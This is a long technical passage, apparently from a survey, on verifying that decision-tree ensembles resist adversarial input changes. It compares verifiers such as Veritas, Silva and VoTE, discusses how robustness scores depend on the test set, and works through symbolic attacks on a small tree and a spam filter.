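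Restricting the search to a few features makes it faster, but then failing to find an attack no longer proves that none exists. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, the full, exact search on random forests hit a six-hour limit on six of ten datasets, with 61–94% of the inputs still unprocessed. On the Covtype dataset, the full search took 5.6 hours. A search limited to 5.6% of the features took 13 minutes but missed an existing attack on about 11% of the inputs. Running the full search only where the restricted one found nothing took 51 minutes. This keeps the guarantee, because an input counts as safe only if the full search finds no attack.

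### Searching for compatible leaves

Chen, Zhang and colleagues represent the problem as a graph. Its vertices are the leaves that the attacker's box reaches, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A single input can reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when every pair in the set is joined by an edge. Checking pairs is enough because boxes that overlap pairwise always share a common point, which is not true of shapes such as discs. The intersection of the boxes is also a box.

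In the three-tree example, the graph has five vertices, because the attacker can't reach the $-3$ leaf of $T_3$. One edge connects $+1$ to $-0.5$, another connects $-2$ to $+3$, and the $0$ leaf of $T_3$ has an edge to each of the other four vertices. The complete sets are $\{+1, -0.5, 0\}$, which sums to 0.5, and $\{-2, +3, 0\}$, which sums to 1.

Listing all complete sets takes too long for a large ensemble, so the algorithm merges a few trees at a time. It replaces two trees with one list of their compatible pairs, each with its own box and summed output, then applies the quick test to the merged lists. Merging $T_1$ and $T_2$ leaves the pairs with sums 0.5 and 1, so the smallest possible total is $0.5 + 0$, and one merge proves stability. The bound is sound after every round of merging and becomes exact once all the trees are in one list, though merging rarely reaches that point for large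 ensembles.

The algorithm repeats this test for ten different limits, narrowing the range each time, to find the largest change it can prove safe. On standard boosted ensembles for nine datasets, the proven distance averaged between 66% and 100% of the true distance, and the algorithm was between 3 and 3,163 times as fast as the exact program. The largest speedup was on the HIGGS physics data, where the average time per input fell from 68 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

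The algorithm works for any attacker whose possible alterations fill a box. A cost-and-budget attacker's alterations fill several boxes, one for each maximal set of features that fits within the budget, and the algorithm must run separately on each. An $L_0$ attacker who can change 2 of 48 features has 1,128 boxes, which is manageable, but one who can change 5 has 1,712,304.

### Best-first search

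Merging spends most of its time on combinations that don't affect the worst case. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, replaced it with a search that always continues from the most dangerous combination so far. They called their tool Veritas and the older algorithm Merge.

Each state in this search is a box of inputs. Some trees have only one reachable leaf in the box, so their output is certain, while the others still have several. The state's score is the sum of the certain outputs and the smallest reachable output of every other tree, so no input in the box can have a lower sum. At each step, Veritas takes the state with the lowest score, picks a tree that still has several reachable leaves, and creates a smaller box for each of those leaves.

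In the three-tree example, the first state is the attacker's whole box, with score $-2.5$. Splitting it on the leaves of $T_1$ gives two states. Where $x_1 < 5$, $T_2$ can output only $-0.5$, and the score is 0.5. Where $x_1 \ge 5$, $T_2$ can output only $+3$, and the score is 1. The lowest score is now 0.5, and each tree has only one possible output in that state, so the smallest possible sum is 0.5 and the model is stable.

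The search gives an exact result if it finishes. It can also stop early, because the lowest score among the open states is always a sound bound on the worst case. Once that score rises above zero, it proves that a positive prediction is stable. To find attacks quickly, Veritas can give less weight to its estimates for the uncertain trees, which favours states that are almost complete. Every complete state gives a concrete altered input, and if its sum has the wrong sign, the model is unstable.

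Veritas can place further restrictions on the attacker, provided that shrinking a state's box can't fix a violation. A budget on the number of changed features meets this condition, because shrinking the box never reduces the number of features that must change. Devos, Meert and Davis used such a budget with a model that predicts a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. Starting from the words "epic" and "challenge", the search added "album", "video" and "remix", which raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude.

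They compared Veritas with Merge and the exact program on boosted ensembles for seven datasets. The table gives the average time per input and, in brackets, the proven safe distance as a share of the true safe distance.

| Dataset | Exact program | Merge | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 37.3 s | 2.9 s (57%) | 0.5 s (99%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 0.3 s (87%) | 6.5 s (91%) |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 2.9 s (46%) | 1.5 s (88%) |
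| ijcnn1 | 9.3 s | 2.8 s (90%) | 0.3 s (99.5%) |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 4.3 s (84%) | 2.2 s (86%) |
| Webspam | 36.2 s | 1.2 s (69%) | 1.3 s (95%) |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.7 s | 0.1 s (92%) | 1.6 s (95%) |

Veritas always proved a larger distance than Merge, and it was faster on four of the seven datasets. The exact program was faster than Veritas only on the model that distinguishes the digit 2 from 6, even though that model had 1,000 trees. Devos, Meert and Davis could not explain this result, but it shows that the number of trees alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify.

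Time limits also work better with Veritas than with the exact program or Merge. The exact program took 114 hours over all the experiments, and stopping each run once its upper and lower bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. Merge can stop only between rounds. On ten Covtype inputs, two rounds took 0.4 seconds on average and three rounds took 11 seconds, while a fourth round ran out of memory.

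### More than two classes

With several classes, an additive ensemble computes one sum per class and predicts the class with the largest sum. The usual approach compares the original class with one other class at a time by subtracting one class's outputs from the other's. This gives a two-class ensemble, to which all the methods above apply. The model is stable if no other class can overtake the original one in these comparisons.

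That reasoning fails for an attacker who needs one particular wrong class. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives an example with three classes and the features age, height and body mass index. One input scores 15, 6 and 18 for classes 0, 1 and 2, so class 0 beats class 1. Another scores 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2, but no input makes class 0 beat both at once. A targeted attack is impossible if there is any class that the target class can't beat, and it may still be impossible when the target can beat each of the others separately.

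An extension of Veritas that searches over all the classes together was tested on 136,000 targeted attacks. On the six real datasets, pairwise comparisons were inconclusive in 7–30% of cases for boosted trees and 9–27% for random forests. These cases concern targeted attacks only, although the paper describes them as incorrect results of the usual robustness check. Pairwise comparisons are exact for checking whether the prediction can change at all, since it changes only if some class overtakes the original.

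On small models with 5 to 40 trees per class or forest, the joint search took about a second or less per attack on average. For boosted trees it was much slower than the pairwise method on most datasets, because it has to consider the trees of every class instead of only two classes.

### Splitting the attacker's box

Abstract interpretation means analysing a program by running it on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, applied it to trees in the verifier Silva. Silva describes sets of inputs as boxes, which lose no information in a tree because a threshold that cuts a box splits it into two smaller boxes.

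For a given box, Silva computes the range of possible scores for each class. It rules out a class if another class's lowest score exceeds that class's highest. Suppose four classes have the ranges 4–6, 0–2, 5–7 and 1–4. The third class always scores at least 5, which rules out the second and fourth, so the first and third remain possible. Silva then goes through the trees one at a time and sorts the boxes it has so far:

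- If only the original class is possible in a box, the box is safe and needs no more work.
- If the original class is impossible, every input in the box is a successful attack, and Silva returns the whole box.
- If the original class and some other class are both possible, Silva splits the box along the leaves of the current tree.

Any box that Silva has to keep splitting through the last tree ends up inside a single leaf of each tree, so the scores for that box are exact. Ranzato and Zanella proved that the procedure is sound, and complete if the starting box equals $A(x)$. A larger starting box acts like a threat model that is too wide, so only proofs of stability carry over to the real attacker. Such a box can still be used to prove stability against attackers written as programs, whose alterations rarely form a box. The method also covers trees whose tests combine two features, such as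 $x_1 - x_2 \le 3$, if shapes called octagons replace the boxes.

The treatment of ties can affect whether an input counts as robust. In one of Ranzato and Zanella's examples, the altered image of a 7 gets equal scores for 2 and 7, and Silva counts this as a successful attack. A library that breaks ties in favour of the original class would still output 7, so the verifier must use the same tie rule as the deployed program.

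*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* describes VoTE, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani. Its first version listed every region of the input box on which the ensemble's output is constant and checked each one. This method is exact and suits any requirement that links inputs to outputs, such as a rule that a probability must stay within a certain range, but the number of regions grows exponentially. The newer version bounds the output of the trees it has not yet processed, then checks whether the requirement holds throughout the region, fails throughout it, or remains uncertain. It splits only the uncertain regions. On a random forest of 25 trees that predicts collisions between two vehicles, this cut the time for 3,000 test inputs from 1,637 seconds to 2.

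With this change, VoTE works much like Silva. Ranzato and Zanella compared the two on images of digits, where the attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a boosted ensemble of 100 trees, Silva verified 10,000 images in 147 seconds and VoTE took 974 seconds. For a random forest of 50 trees, Silva took 4,353 seconds and VoTE took 7,704. VoTE was faster on one of the smaller forests, but it did not finish within seven hours on the largest model of each kind.

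These times do not apply to stronger attackers. In the comparison of Veritas, Merge and the exact program, the nearest successful attack on the MNIST model was on average 10.4 brightness levels away, so an attacker limited to 1 level can reach far fewer leaves. Devos, Meert and Davis left Silva and VoTE out of their comparison both for this reason and because neither tool computes a distance.

A few inputs can account for most of the running time. In one of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's longest experiments, a single image took 34% of the total. Silva averaged 0.8 seconds per input on a boosted ensemble of 25 trees for the Sensorless dataset, but the slowest input took 23 minutes.

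### Choosing a method

For a single tree, passing the attacker's box down the tree is enough, because it gives an exact answer in linear time. For an ensemble, the quick test is a sensible first step, since it takes very little computation and any input it proves stable needs no further work. An attack search can then identify many of the unstable inputs, so that only the remaining inputs need a full verifier.

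If the attacker's possible alterations form a box, Veritas is a good default. Varshney and colleagues still called it the state of the art in 2026, and it gives a usable bound even if it is stopped early. Its multi-class version is the better choice if the attacker needs one particular wrong class. Silva is a reasonable alternative for a yes-or-no answer at a small fixed limit, and it returns boxes of successful attacks. VoTE is useful when the requirement concerns the model's numerical output as well as its class.

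The mixed-integer program is worth its longer running time when the answer must be the exact smallest change, when the limit is on Euclidean distance, or when features depend on one another. Measurements suggest keeping the model small in these cases. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) ran the program with the free solver SCIP on random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9. The running time grew exponentially, or as a high-degree polynomial, with both depth and number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times as fast. The paper also found that training methods that quickly produced models with good accuracy under attack tended to produce models that were slow to verify. It therefore makes sense to time the verifier on a few inputs before choosing a model, or to train an ensemble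 designed for fast verification, as in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024).

All of these methods benefit from knowing the original input, because any test whose outcome the attacker can't change becomes a constant. Programs with two unknown inputs, which can show whether a feature ever matters, lose much of this advantage.

With any verifier, a time limit per input keeps a few hard cases from holding up the rest. If some inputs are left undecided, the score is a range. With a limit of one second per image, Silva took about 15 minutes to check 10,000 images of digits on a random forest of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 25. The forest was both correct and stable on 43.0% of the images, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

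## How a robustness score depends on the test set

A verifier's proof for an input $x$ covers exactly the inputs the attacker can make from $x$. The spam filter is stable for a budget of 2 at the message with 3 links and 6 flagged words. If the message had 5 flagged words instead, the spammer could cut them to 1, using 1 unit of the budget, and the filter would accept it. The proof for the first message doesn't cover this second one, which could just as easily have been in the test set.

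Calzavara and colleagues mainly criticize the robustness score for depending on the test set. People use the score to judge how robust a model will be on future inputs, which will differ at least slightly from those in the test set.

### Two test sets for one tree

Their illustration uses the running tree and an $L_1$ attacker, who can change the two features by at most 0.75 in total. The tree is unstable in narrow bands along its decision boundaries. For example, where $x_1$ is well below 10, the boundary is at $x_2 = 5$ and the band runs from 4.25 to 5.75.

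In one example, two test sets have ten points each, and the points of one set are close to those of the other. The tree classifies nine points correctly in each set, so its accuracy is 0.9 on both. In the first set, two of the nine correct points lie in the unstable bands, so the robustness score is 0.7. In the second, five do, so the score is 0.4. Someone who had only the first set would think the tree much safer than someone who had only the second would.

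### Neighbourhoods and resilience

Calzavara and colleagues respond by treating each test input $x$ as one sample from a neighbourhood $N(x)$, the set of inputs that could have been sampled in its place. Any definition of closeness would do. In their experiments, the neighbourhood is a box that extends a distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$ along every feature:

$$N(x) = \{z : |z_f - x_f| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every feature } f\}.$$

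A model $g$ is **resilient** at $x$ if it is robust at $x$ and stable at every $z$ in $N(x)$. The resilience score is the share of test inputs at which this holds:

$$R(g,D)=\frac{|\{x\in D : g \text{ is resilient at } x\}|}{|D|}.$$

Resilience at $x$ includes robustness at $x$, so every input that counts towards $R$ also counts towards the robustness score $r$. Since $r$ cannot exceed the accuracy $a$, we have $R \le r \le a$.

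If the $L_1$ attacker again has $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $-1$ is the correct class of $(8, 6)$, the tree is robust at that point, because the attacker would have to lower $x_2$ by 1 to change the prediction. It is not resilient, because the neighbour $(8, 5.5)$ is only 0.5 from the boundary. In the illustration with ten points, the resilience score is 0.4 for both test sets.

The definition has a simpler form when the attacker can move any feature up or down by at least a small amount, as many attackers can. If the model is resilient at $x$, we can walk from $x$ to any neighbour in small steps, each of which the attacker could make. The model is stable at every point on the way, so the prediction never changes. All the neighbours, and everything the attacker can make from them, therefore get the same prediction as $x$. For an $L_\infty$ attacker with limit $\delta$, resilience is equivalent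 to robustness against a limit of $\delta + \varepsilon$, which an ordinary verifier can check. Calzavara and colleagues instead check whether $N(x)$ lies inside a stable region that they compute once for the whole model.

Resilience is not the same as stability under a larger attack limit when the attacker can't change some feature, such as the domain's age in the spam filter. A message with many flagged words from a domain aged exactly 365 days has neighbours on both sides of the filter's age threshold. The filter gives different predictions for neighbours on opposite sides, yet it can be stable at all of them because the attacker can't change the domain's age.

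### An experiment with 100 synthetic test sets

To see whether the problem occurs with real data, Calzavara and colleagues used the four datasets for which they had chosen attack sizes $\delta$. For each dataset, they trained two ensembles of 7 trees of depth 3, one with scikit-learn and one with TREANT, a method that accounts for attacks during training. They trained on 80% of the data and kept the rest as a test set. The attacker could change any one feature by up to $\delta$.

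They then made 100 synthetic test sets by replacing every input in the original set with a random neighbour, and calculated the exact robustness score on each. They considered only cases where accuracy stayed roughly the same. They repeated this for four values of $\varepsilon$ per dataset. The table gives some of the results, with the lowest and highest scores over the synthetic sets.

| Dataset and training | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, synthetic | Robustness, original | Robustness, synthetic |
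|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, standard | 0.04 | 0.714 | 0.688–0.727 | 0.649 | 0.630–0.701 |
| Cod-RNA, standard | 0.04 | 0.775 | 0.768–0.775 | 0.686 | 0.650–0.686 |
| Breast cancer, standard | 0.07 | 0.948 | 0.941–0.956 | 0.926 | 0.904–0.956 |
| Sensorless, TREANT | 0.06 | 1.000 | 0.990–1.000 | 0.999 | 0.962–0.999 |

The robustness score varied by up to 0.07, and accuracy by at most 0.04. The TREANT models had higher robustness scores on all four original test sets, but their scores still varied by up to 0.06. Calzavara and colleagues point out that 100 random sets are unlikely to include the worst one, so the real gap may be larger. The original test set did not always give the highest score. On Diabetes, some synthetic sets gave the standard model a score 0.05 higher.

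### Ordinary sampling error

A score from a finite sample also has sampling error. If the test inputs are independent random draws from the population the model will face, $r$ estimates the share of that population on which the model is robust. The usual way to express the uncertainty in this estimate is a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

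With ten test inputs, the confidence intervals are very wide. At the 95% level, 7 robust inputs out of 10 give an interval from 0.35 to 0.93, and 4 out of 10 give one from 0.12 to 0.74. Two random test sets of ten could therefore easily produce scores of 0.7 and 0.4 by chance. The illustration shows the idea clearly but is poor evidence that the problem matters.

The Diabetes result is not much stronger. With about 154 test inputs, a score of 0.649 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.72. That interval is twice as wide as the spread over the synthetic sets, so reporting it already conveys more uncertainty than the experiment revealed.

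Cod-RNA differs in having about 11,900 test inputs, so the interval around 0.686 runs only from 0.68 to 0.69. The lowest synthetic score, 0.650, is well below it. Bad luck in drawing the neighbours doesn't explain this well either. If the draws are independent, gains and losses over so many inputs mostly cancel out, and 100 scores should rarely span more than about 0.025. These span 0.036, and the highest only equals the original score. Perhaps the range includes the original set, and the added noise lowers robustness on nearly every other set. In that case the noise has changed the data systematically, and the original test set wasn't a lucky draw.

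More data reduces sampling error, though slowly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many samples are enough. For a share such as $r$, an error of at most $h$ with probability $1-\alpha$ needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2h^2}$$

inputs. At the 95% level, this is 738 inputs for an error of 0.05 and about 18,400 for an error of 0.01.

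A confidence interval only estimates how common weak spots are among randomly drawn inputs, however large the sample. Resilience concerns the surroundings of particular inputs and involves no probabilities. The difference matters in security because attackers don't choose their starting points at random. A spammer who learns that messages with 5 flagged words are easier to disguise will write more of them. But the resilience score is also a share of a test set, so it needs a confidence interval as much as the robustness score does.

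### What counts as a neighbour

A box only roughly describes the inputs that could have been sampled, because it treats features as continuous and independent. It therefore contains impossible inputs, such as messages with 5.5 flagged words. These can cause false alarms, as a threat model that is too wide can, but they can't make a proof wrong. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) distinguishes three assumptions about which inputs matter: all of them, those that satisfy stated constraints, or those that follow some distribution. Calzavara and colleagues motivate resilience with the third assumption but use the first within each box.

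As a safeguard, the synthetic sets in the experiment had to give accuracy similar to that on the original test set. This is a weak check, since a model can be right equally often on data that look nothing like the original. The accuracy also wasn't always that similar. The TREANT model for Breast cancer had an accuracy of 0.970 on the original test set, but with $\varepsilon = 0.08$ it scored between 0.926 and 0.956 on the synthetic ones. A wrong prediction never counts as robust, so some of the drop in robustness there comes from the drop in accuracy.

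Two methods from work on neural networks generate more realistic new inputs. Li and colleagues use probabilistic programs, which build an input through a series of random choices whose structure a domain expert can specify. *GREAT Score* (2023) draws inputs from a trained generative model. Both methods can preserve the relationships between features, but any guarantee holds for the generator's distribution, which may not match the real one.

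The neighbourhood size $\varepsilon$ is also a choice. At $\varepsilon = 0$ resilience is the same as robustness, and increasing $\varepsilon$ can only lower the score. Calzavara and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.04 for Diabetes and Cod-RNA but 0.05 to 0.08 for Breast cancer, so a resilience score is hard to interpret without its $\varepsilon$. Measurement error would be a reasonable basis for choosing $\varepsilon$. If repeated readings of a blood test differ by 2% of its range, $\varepsilon$ should be at least 0.02 for that feature. Without such a basis, it is better to report $R$ for several values of $\varepsilon$, much as Li and colleagues plot robustness as a curve.

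### The true classes of neighbours

Nobody knows the correct class of an input that was never collected. Calzavara and colleagues therefore require the prediction to be correct only at $x$ and to stay the same at the neighbours of $x$.

That solves only part of the problem. By the small-steps argument, if the attacker can move every feature, a model that is resilient at $x$ must give all the neighbours the class of $x$. If the true class changes inside the neighbourhood, a perfect classifier isn't resilient at $x$. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) raises the same difficulty for robustness. Some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary between classes, so no classifier should be expected to withstand large changes there.

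Two test inputs of different classes can't both be resilient if their neighbourhoods overlap. One can count such pairs before running any verifier, and if there are many, $\varepsilon$ is too large for the data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that image test sets don't contain such pairs, because images of different classes are rarely close together. There is less reason to expect this of tabular data with few features. The classes probably overlap a good deal in Diabetes, where the ensembles were right only about 71–73% of the time.

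### The remaining dependence on the test set

Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge that resilience is "still a data-dependent property", but they argue that the dependence is much weaker and that measuring a model's performance requires a good test set anyway.

A precise version of this claim follows from the definition. Suppose we replace every input in a test set $D$ with one of its neighbours, each neighbour has the same true class as the original, and the attacker can change every feature. The model is then robust at the replacement of every resilient input, so the robustness score on the new set is at least $R(g,D)$, whichever neighbours we choose.

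The resilience score itself has no such floor. With the $L_1$ attacker and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the running tree is resilient at $(8, 6.3)$ but not at $(8, 6.2)$, if $-1$ is correct for both. Two similar test sets can therefore have quite different resilience scores, just as they can have different robustness scores. Resilience adds a safety margin around each test input, but it gives no protection for inputs unlike any in the test set, such as a new family of malware.

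### Other remedies and later use

Two years earlier, Giraudon and colleagues had made a similar criticism of the average distance an attacker must move an input to cause an error. They split 100 test images into the 50 easiest and the 50 hardest for the model. The two halves' averages differed by 38% of their sum for one neural network and 44% for another. When they divided each distance by a measure of how easy the input is, these figures fell to 8% and 12%.

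This correction relies on the model's output changing steadily as an input approaches the boundary, which doesn't happen in a tree. The tree in our running example gives the same output at $(8, 6)$ and $(8, 60)$, although the first is close to a boundary and the second is far from any.

A more drastic remedy is to drop the test set and require stability at every possible input. If the input space is continuous and the attacker can change every feature, no classifier that predicts more than one class can meet this requirement, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva consider both the local and global definitions problematic and attempts to certify robustness futile. Their objection is fair against any claim that a model is safe everywhere, but a proof for a stated set of inputs is still valid for that set. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025)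 uses a finite sample to estimate a lower bound on average robustness over the whole distribution, which does not require stability everywhere.

Later work on trees has used the underlying stability analysis more than the resilience score. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) applies the analysis to discrimination, treating a change of gender, for example, as an attack. Relying on a test set is a particular weakness when checking for discrimination, because representative data on minorities can be hard to collect. Yet three of the researchers who proposed resilience returned to ordinary robustness in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, citing its popularity and relative ease. They left an extension beyond the test set for future work.

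## Finding where a single tree cannot be made to change its prediction

A resilience check has to cover infinitely many neighbours of each input, so Calzavara and colleagues compute the stable region of the whole model in advance. For a single tree, they make one pass from the root to the leaves and then compare the leaves.

An input near a threshold can still be stable, because the tree may not use that threshold for the input or its altered versions. The running tree tests whether $x_1 \le 10$ and then compares $x_2$ with 5 or with 8. Suppose the attacker can change one feature by at most 1. On the square from 0 to 20 in both features, 28% of the area is within reach of some threshold, but only 11% is unstable. For example, $(3, 8.5)$ is close to the threshold $x_2 = 8$, but the tree uses that threshold only when $x_1 > 10$, which the attacker cannot reach from $x_1 = 3$. To find the unstable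 region, we have to track which thresholds each input and its altered versions meet.

### Symbolic attacks

The basic object in the analysis is the symbolic attack, which has three parts: a box of original inputs, a box of altered versions, and a cost. Call the two boxes "before" and "after". Here is one for the running tree, where $\mathbb{R}$ means that $x_2$ can have any value:

$$(10, 11] \times \mathbb{R} \;\triangleright\; (9, 10] \times \mathbb{R}, \qquad \text{cost } 1.$$

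It describes every input whose $x_1$ is just above the threshold of 10 and that the attacker can move to the left side of the threshold at a cost of 1. A round bracket excludes the endpoint and a square bracket includes it. The original value can be 11, because lowering it by 1 gives exactly 10, which satisfies $x_1 \le 10$. The value after the attack cannot be 9, because the original was above 10 and fell by at most 1.

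The attacker can't move an input from every point in the before box to every point in the after box. For example, the attacker can lower $x_1$ from 10.9 to 9.9 but not to 9.5. When the cost is 0, the two boxes are the same, and the symbolic attack describes inputs that the attacker has not changed.

Changes that cross no threshold don't need their own symbolic attack. For example, if the attacker raises $x_1$ from 7 to 7.5, the input takes the same path as before. A finite list of symbolic attacks can therefore describe infinitely many attacks.

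### Annotating the nodes

The algorithm attaches a list of symbolic attacks to each node. The root's list has one attack, whose boxes both cover the whole input space and whose cost is 0, because every input passes through the root whatever the attacker does.

Now take a node that tests $x_f \le v$, and suppose the attacker can lower feature $f$ by up to $\ell$ and raise it by up to $u$, at cost $c_f$. If the attacker hasn't yet changed $f$, each symbolic attack at the node gives at most two for the left child:

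- One keeps the inputs that already fall on the left. The algorithm cuts both boxes down to $x_f \le v$ and leaves the cost as it was.
- The other adds the inputs that the attacker can push across. Their original values lie in $(v, v+\ell]$ and their altered values in $(v-\ell, v]$. The cost rises by $c_f$, and the algorithm drops this symbolic attack if the new cost exceeds the budget $b$.

The right child works the same way in the other direction. Inputs with $x_f$ in $(v-u, v]$ can move to $(v, v+u]$.

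A tree can test the same feature $f$ more than once on a path, but a single change to $f$ should count only once. If $f$ has already been changed, the algorithm cuts the after box at the new threshold, adds no cost, and trims the before box to the inputs that the attacker can still move into the smaller after box. Suppose the tree in the running example had a second test, $x_1 \le 9.5$, below the first. Of the inputs in $(10, 11]$ that the attacker pushed across the threshold at 10, only those in $(10, 10.5]$ can also be moved to 9.5 or lower.

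Number the nodes of the running tree so that node 1 is the root and node 2 is its left child, which tests $x_2 \le 5$. Node 3 is the leaf below it that predicts $+1$, and node 4 is the leaf that predicts $-1$. Each feature costs 1 to change and the budget is 1. The annotations are:

| Node | Before: $x_1$ | Before: $x_2$ | After: $x_1$ | After: $x_2$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\le 10$ | any | $\le 10$ | any | 0 |
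| 2 | $(10, 11]$ | any | $(9, 10]$ | any | 1 |
| 3 | $\le 10$ | $\le 5$ | $\le 10$ | $\le 5$ | 0 |
| 3 | $\le 10$ | $(5, 6]$ | $\le 10$ | $(4, 5]$ | 1 |
| 3 | $(10, 11]$ | $\le 5$ | $(9, 10]$ | $\le 5$ | 1 |
| 4 | $\le 10$ | $> 5$ | $\le 10$ | $> 5$ | 0 |
| 4 | $\le 10$ | $(4, 5]$ | $\le 10$ | $(5, 6]$ | 1 |
| 4 | $(10, 11]$ | $> 5$ | $(9, 10]$ | $> 5$ | 1 |

An input can thus reach node 3 with no change, with a lower $x_2$, or with a lower $x_1$. Lowering both would use 2 units, which is over the budget, so there is no fourth row.

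On the other side of the root, node 5 tests $x_2 \le 8$. Its leaves are node 6, which predicts $+1$, and node 7, which predicts $-1$. Each leaf also gets three symbolic attacks, one of cost 0 and two of cost 1.

### Comparing the leaves

The tree is unstable at an input if the input reaches one leaf without an attack and the attacker can send it to another leaf with a different class. For each pair of leaves with different classes, the algorithm uses the annotations to intersect the before box of the first leaf's cost-0 symbolic attack with the before box of each positive-cost symbolic attack at the second. Any input in one of these intersections starts in the first leaf and may end up in the second.

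Leaf 4 predicts $-1$ and leaf 6 predicts $+1$. Without an attack, inputs reach leaf 4 if $x_1 \le 10$ and $x_2 > 5$. One of the symbolic attacks at leaf 6 raises $x_1$ above 10, and its before box is $x_1 \in (9, 10]$ and $x_2 \le 8$. This box intersects leaf 4's region in $(9, 10] \times (5, 8]$. At $(9.5, 7)$, for instance, the attacker can raise $x_1$ to 10.5 and change the prediction from $-1$ to $+1$.

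The running tree has 16 such intersections. Ten are empty, and the other six make up the unstable region. The last column gives each box's area within the square from 0 to 20.

| Starts in leaf | Ends in leaf | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ($+1$) | 4 ($-1$) | $\le 10$ | $(4, 5]$ | 10 |
| 4 ($-1$) | 3 ($+1$) | $\le 10$ | $(5, 6]$ | 10 |
| 4 ($-1$) | 6 ($+1$) | $(9, 10]$ | $(5, 8]$ | 3 |
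| 6 ($+1$) | 7 ($-1$) | $> 10$ | $(7, 8]$ | 10 |
| 6 ($+1$) | 4 ($-1$) | $(10, 11]$ | $(5, 8]$ | 3 |
| 7 ($-1$) | 6 ($+1$) | $> 10$ | $(8, 9]$ | 10 |

The areas sum to 46, but this counts two unit squares twice. In $(9, 10] \times (5, 6]$ the attacker can flip the prediction by changing either feature, so two boxes contain it, and the same is true of $(10, 11] \times (7, 8]$. The unstable area is therefore $46 - 2 = 44$ out of 400, or 11%.

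We can check this by cutting the square into vertical strips. For $x_1$ up to 9, the tree is unstable when $x_2$ is in $(4, 6]$, which gives an area of $9 \times 2 = 18$. For $x_1$ from 9 to 10 the unstable values of $x_2$ are $(4, 8]$, and for $x_1$ from 10 to 11 they are $(5, 9]$, for an area of 4 each. For $x_1$ beyond 11 they are $(7, 9]$, for an area of 18. The total is again 44.

The threshold at $x_1 = 10$ matters only when $x_2$ is between 5 and 8. Below 5 both sides predict $+1$, and above 8 both predict $-1$, so crossing the threshold there does not change the prediction. Leaves 3 and 7 have different classes, but the attacker would have to change $x_2$ by more than 3 to get from one to the other.

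### Letting the attacker change both features

Suppose the budget is 2, so that the attacker can change both features by up to 1 each. Every leaf now gets a fourth symbolic attack, of cost 2, and two of these give new unstable boxes:

- $(10, 11] \times (4, 5]$, where inputs can move from leaf 6 to leaf 4.
- $(9, 10] \times (8, 9]$, where inputs can move from leaf 4 to leaf 6.

Each has an area of 1 and overlaps none of the others. The areas of the eight boxes sum to 48, and subtracting the same two overlaps leaves 46, or 11.5% of the square. In the strip calculation, the unstable values of $x_2$ become $(4, 9]$ in both middle strips, so the unstable area in each rises from 4 to 5.

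The new boxes are the corners where the decision boundary bends. At $(10.5, 4.5)$ the tree predicts $+1$. If the attacker lowers only $x_1$, the input moves to leaf 3, which also predicts $+1$, and raising only $x_2$ keeps it in leaf 6. Changing both moves it to $(9.5, 5.5)$ in leaf 4, which predicts $-1$. Similarly, at the other corner, an input at $(9.5, 8.5)$ reaches leaf 6 and changes its prediction only if the attacker both raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$.

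These percentages depend on the square chosen. For the same tree and attacker, with a budget of 1, a square from 0 to 100 has 204 unstable units out of 10,000, or about 2%. The boxes are therefore a more reliable output than the percentages.

### Unequal costs and one-way changes

The same procedure works for the spam filter. It classifies a message from a domain at most 365 days old as spam if the message has more than 4 flagged words, or if it has more than 2 links and more than 1 flagged word. The spammer can remove up to 2 links at a cost of 2 and up to 4 flagged words at a cost of 1.

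No symbolic attack ever crosses the age threshold, since the attacker can move that feature by exactly 0. The other features can only fall, so all the pushes go to the left. With a budget of 3, comparing the leaves gives four boxes, all for domains of at most 365 days:

| Links | Flagged words | What the spammer cuts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5 to 8 | Flagged words | 1 |
| 3 or more | 2 to 5 | Flagged words | 1 |
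| 3 or 4 | 2 to 4 | Links | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 to 8 | Both | 3 |

The example message, with 3 links and 6 flagged words, lies only in the last box, which agrees with the earlier check of that message. The table also covers every other message. For instance, a message from a young domain with 5 or more links and 6 or more flagged words is spam whatever this spammer does. No accepted message appears in any box, because cutting links or flagged words can't turn an accepted message into spam.

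### Why the analysis misses nothing

Let $U$ be the list of symbolic attacks that the analysis returns for a tree $t$. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the analysis is sound, meaning that for every input $x$ and every $z$ in $A(x)$ with $t(z) \ne t(x)$, some symbolic attack in $U$ has $x$ in its before box and $z$ in its after box. The tree is therefore stable at every input that lies in none of the before boxes.

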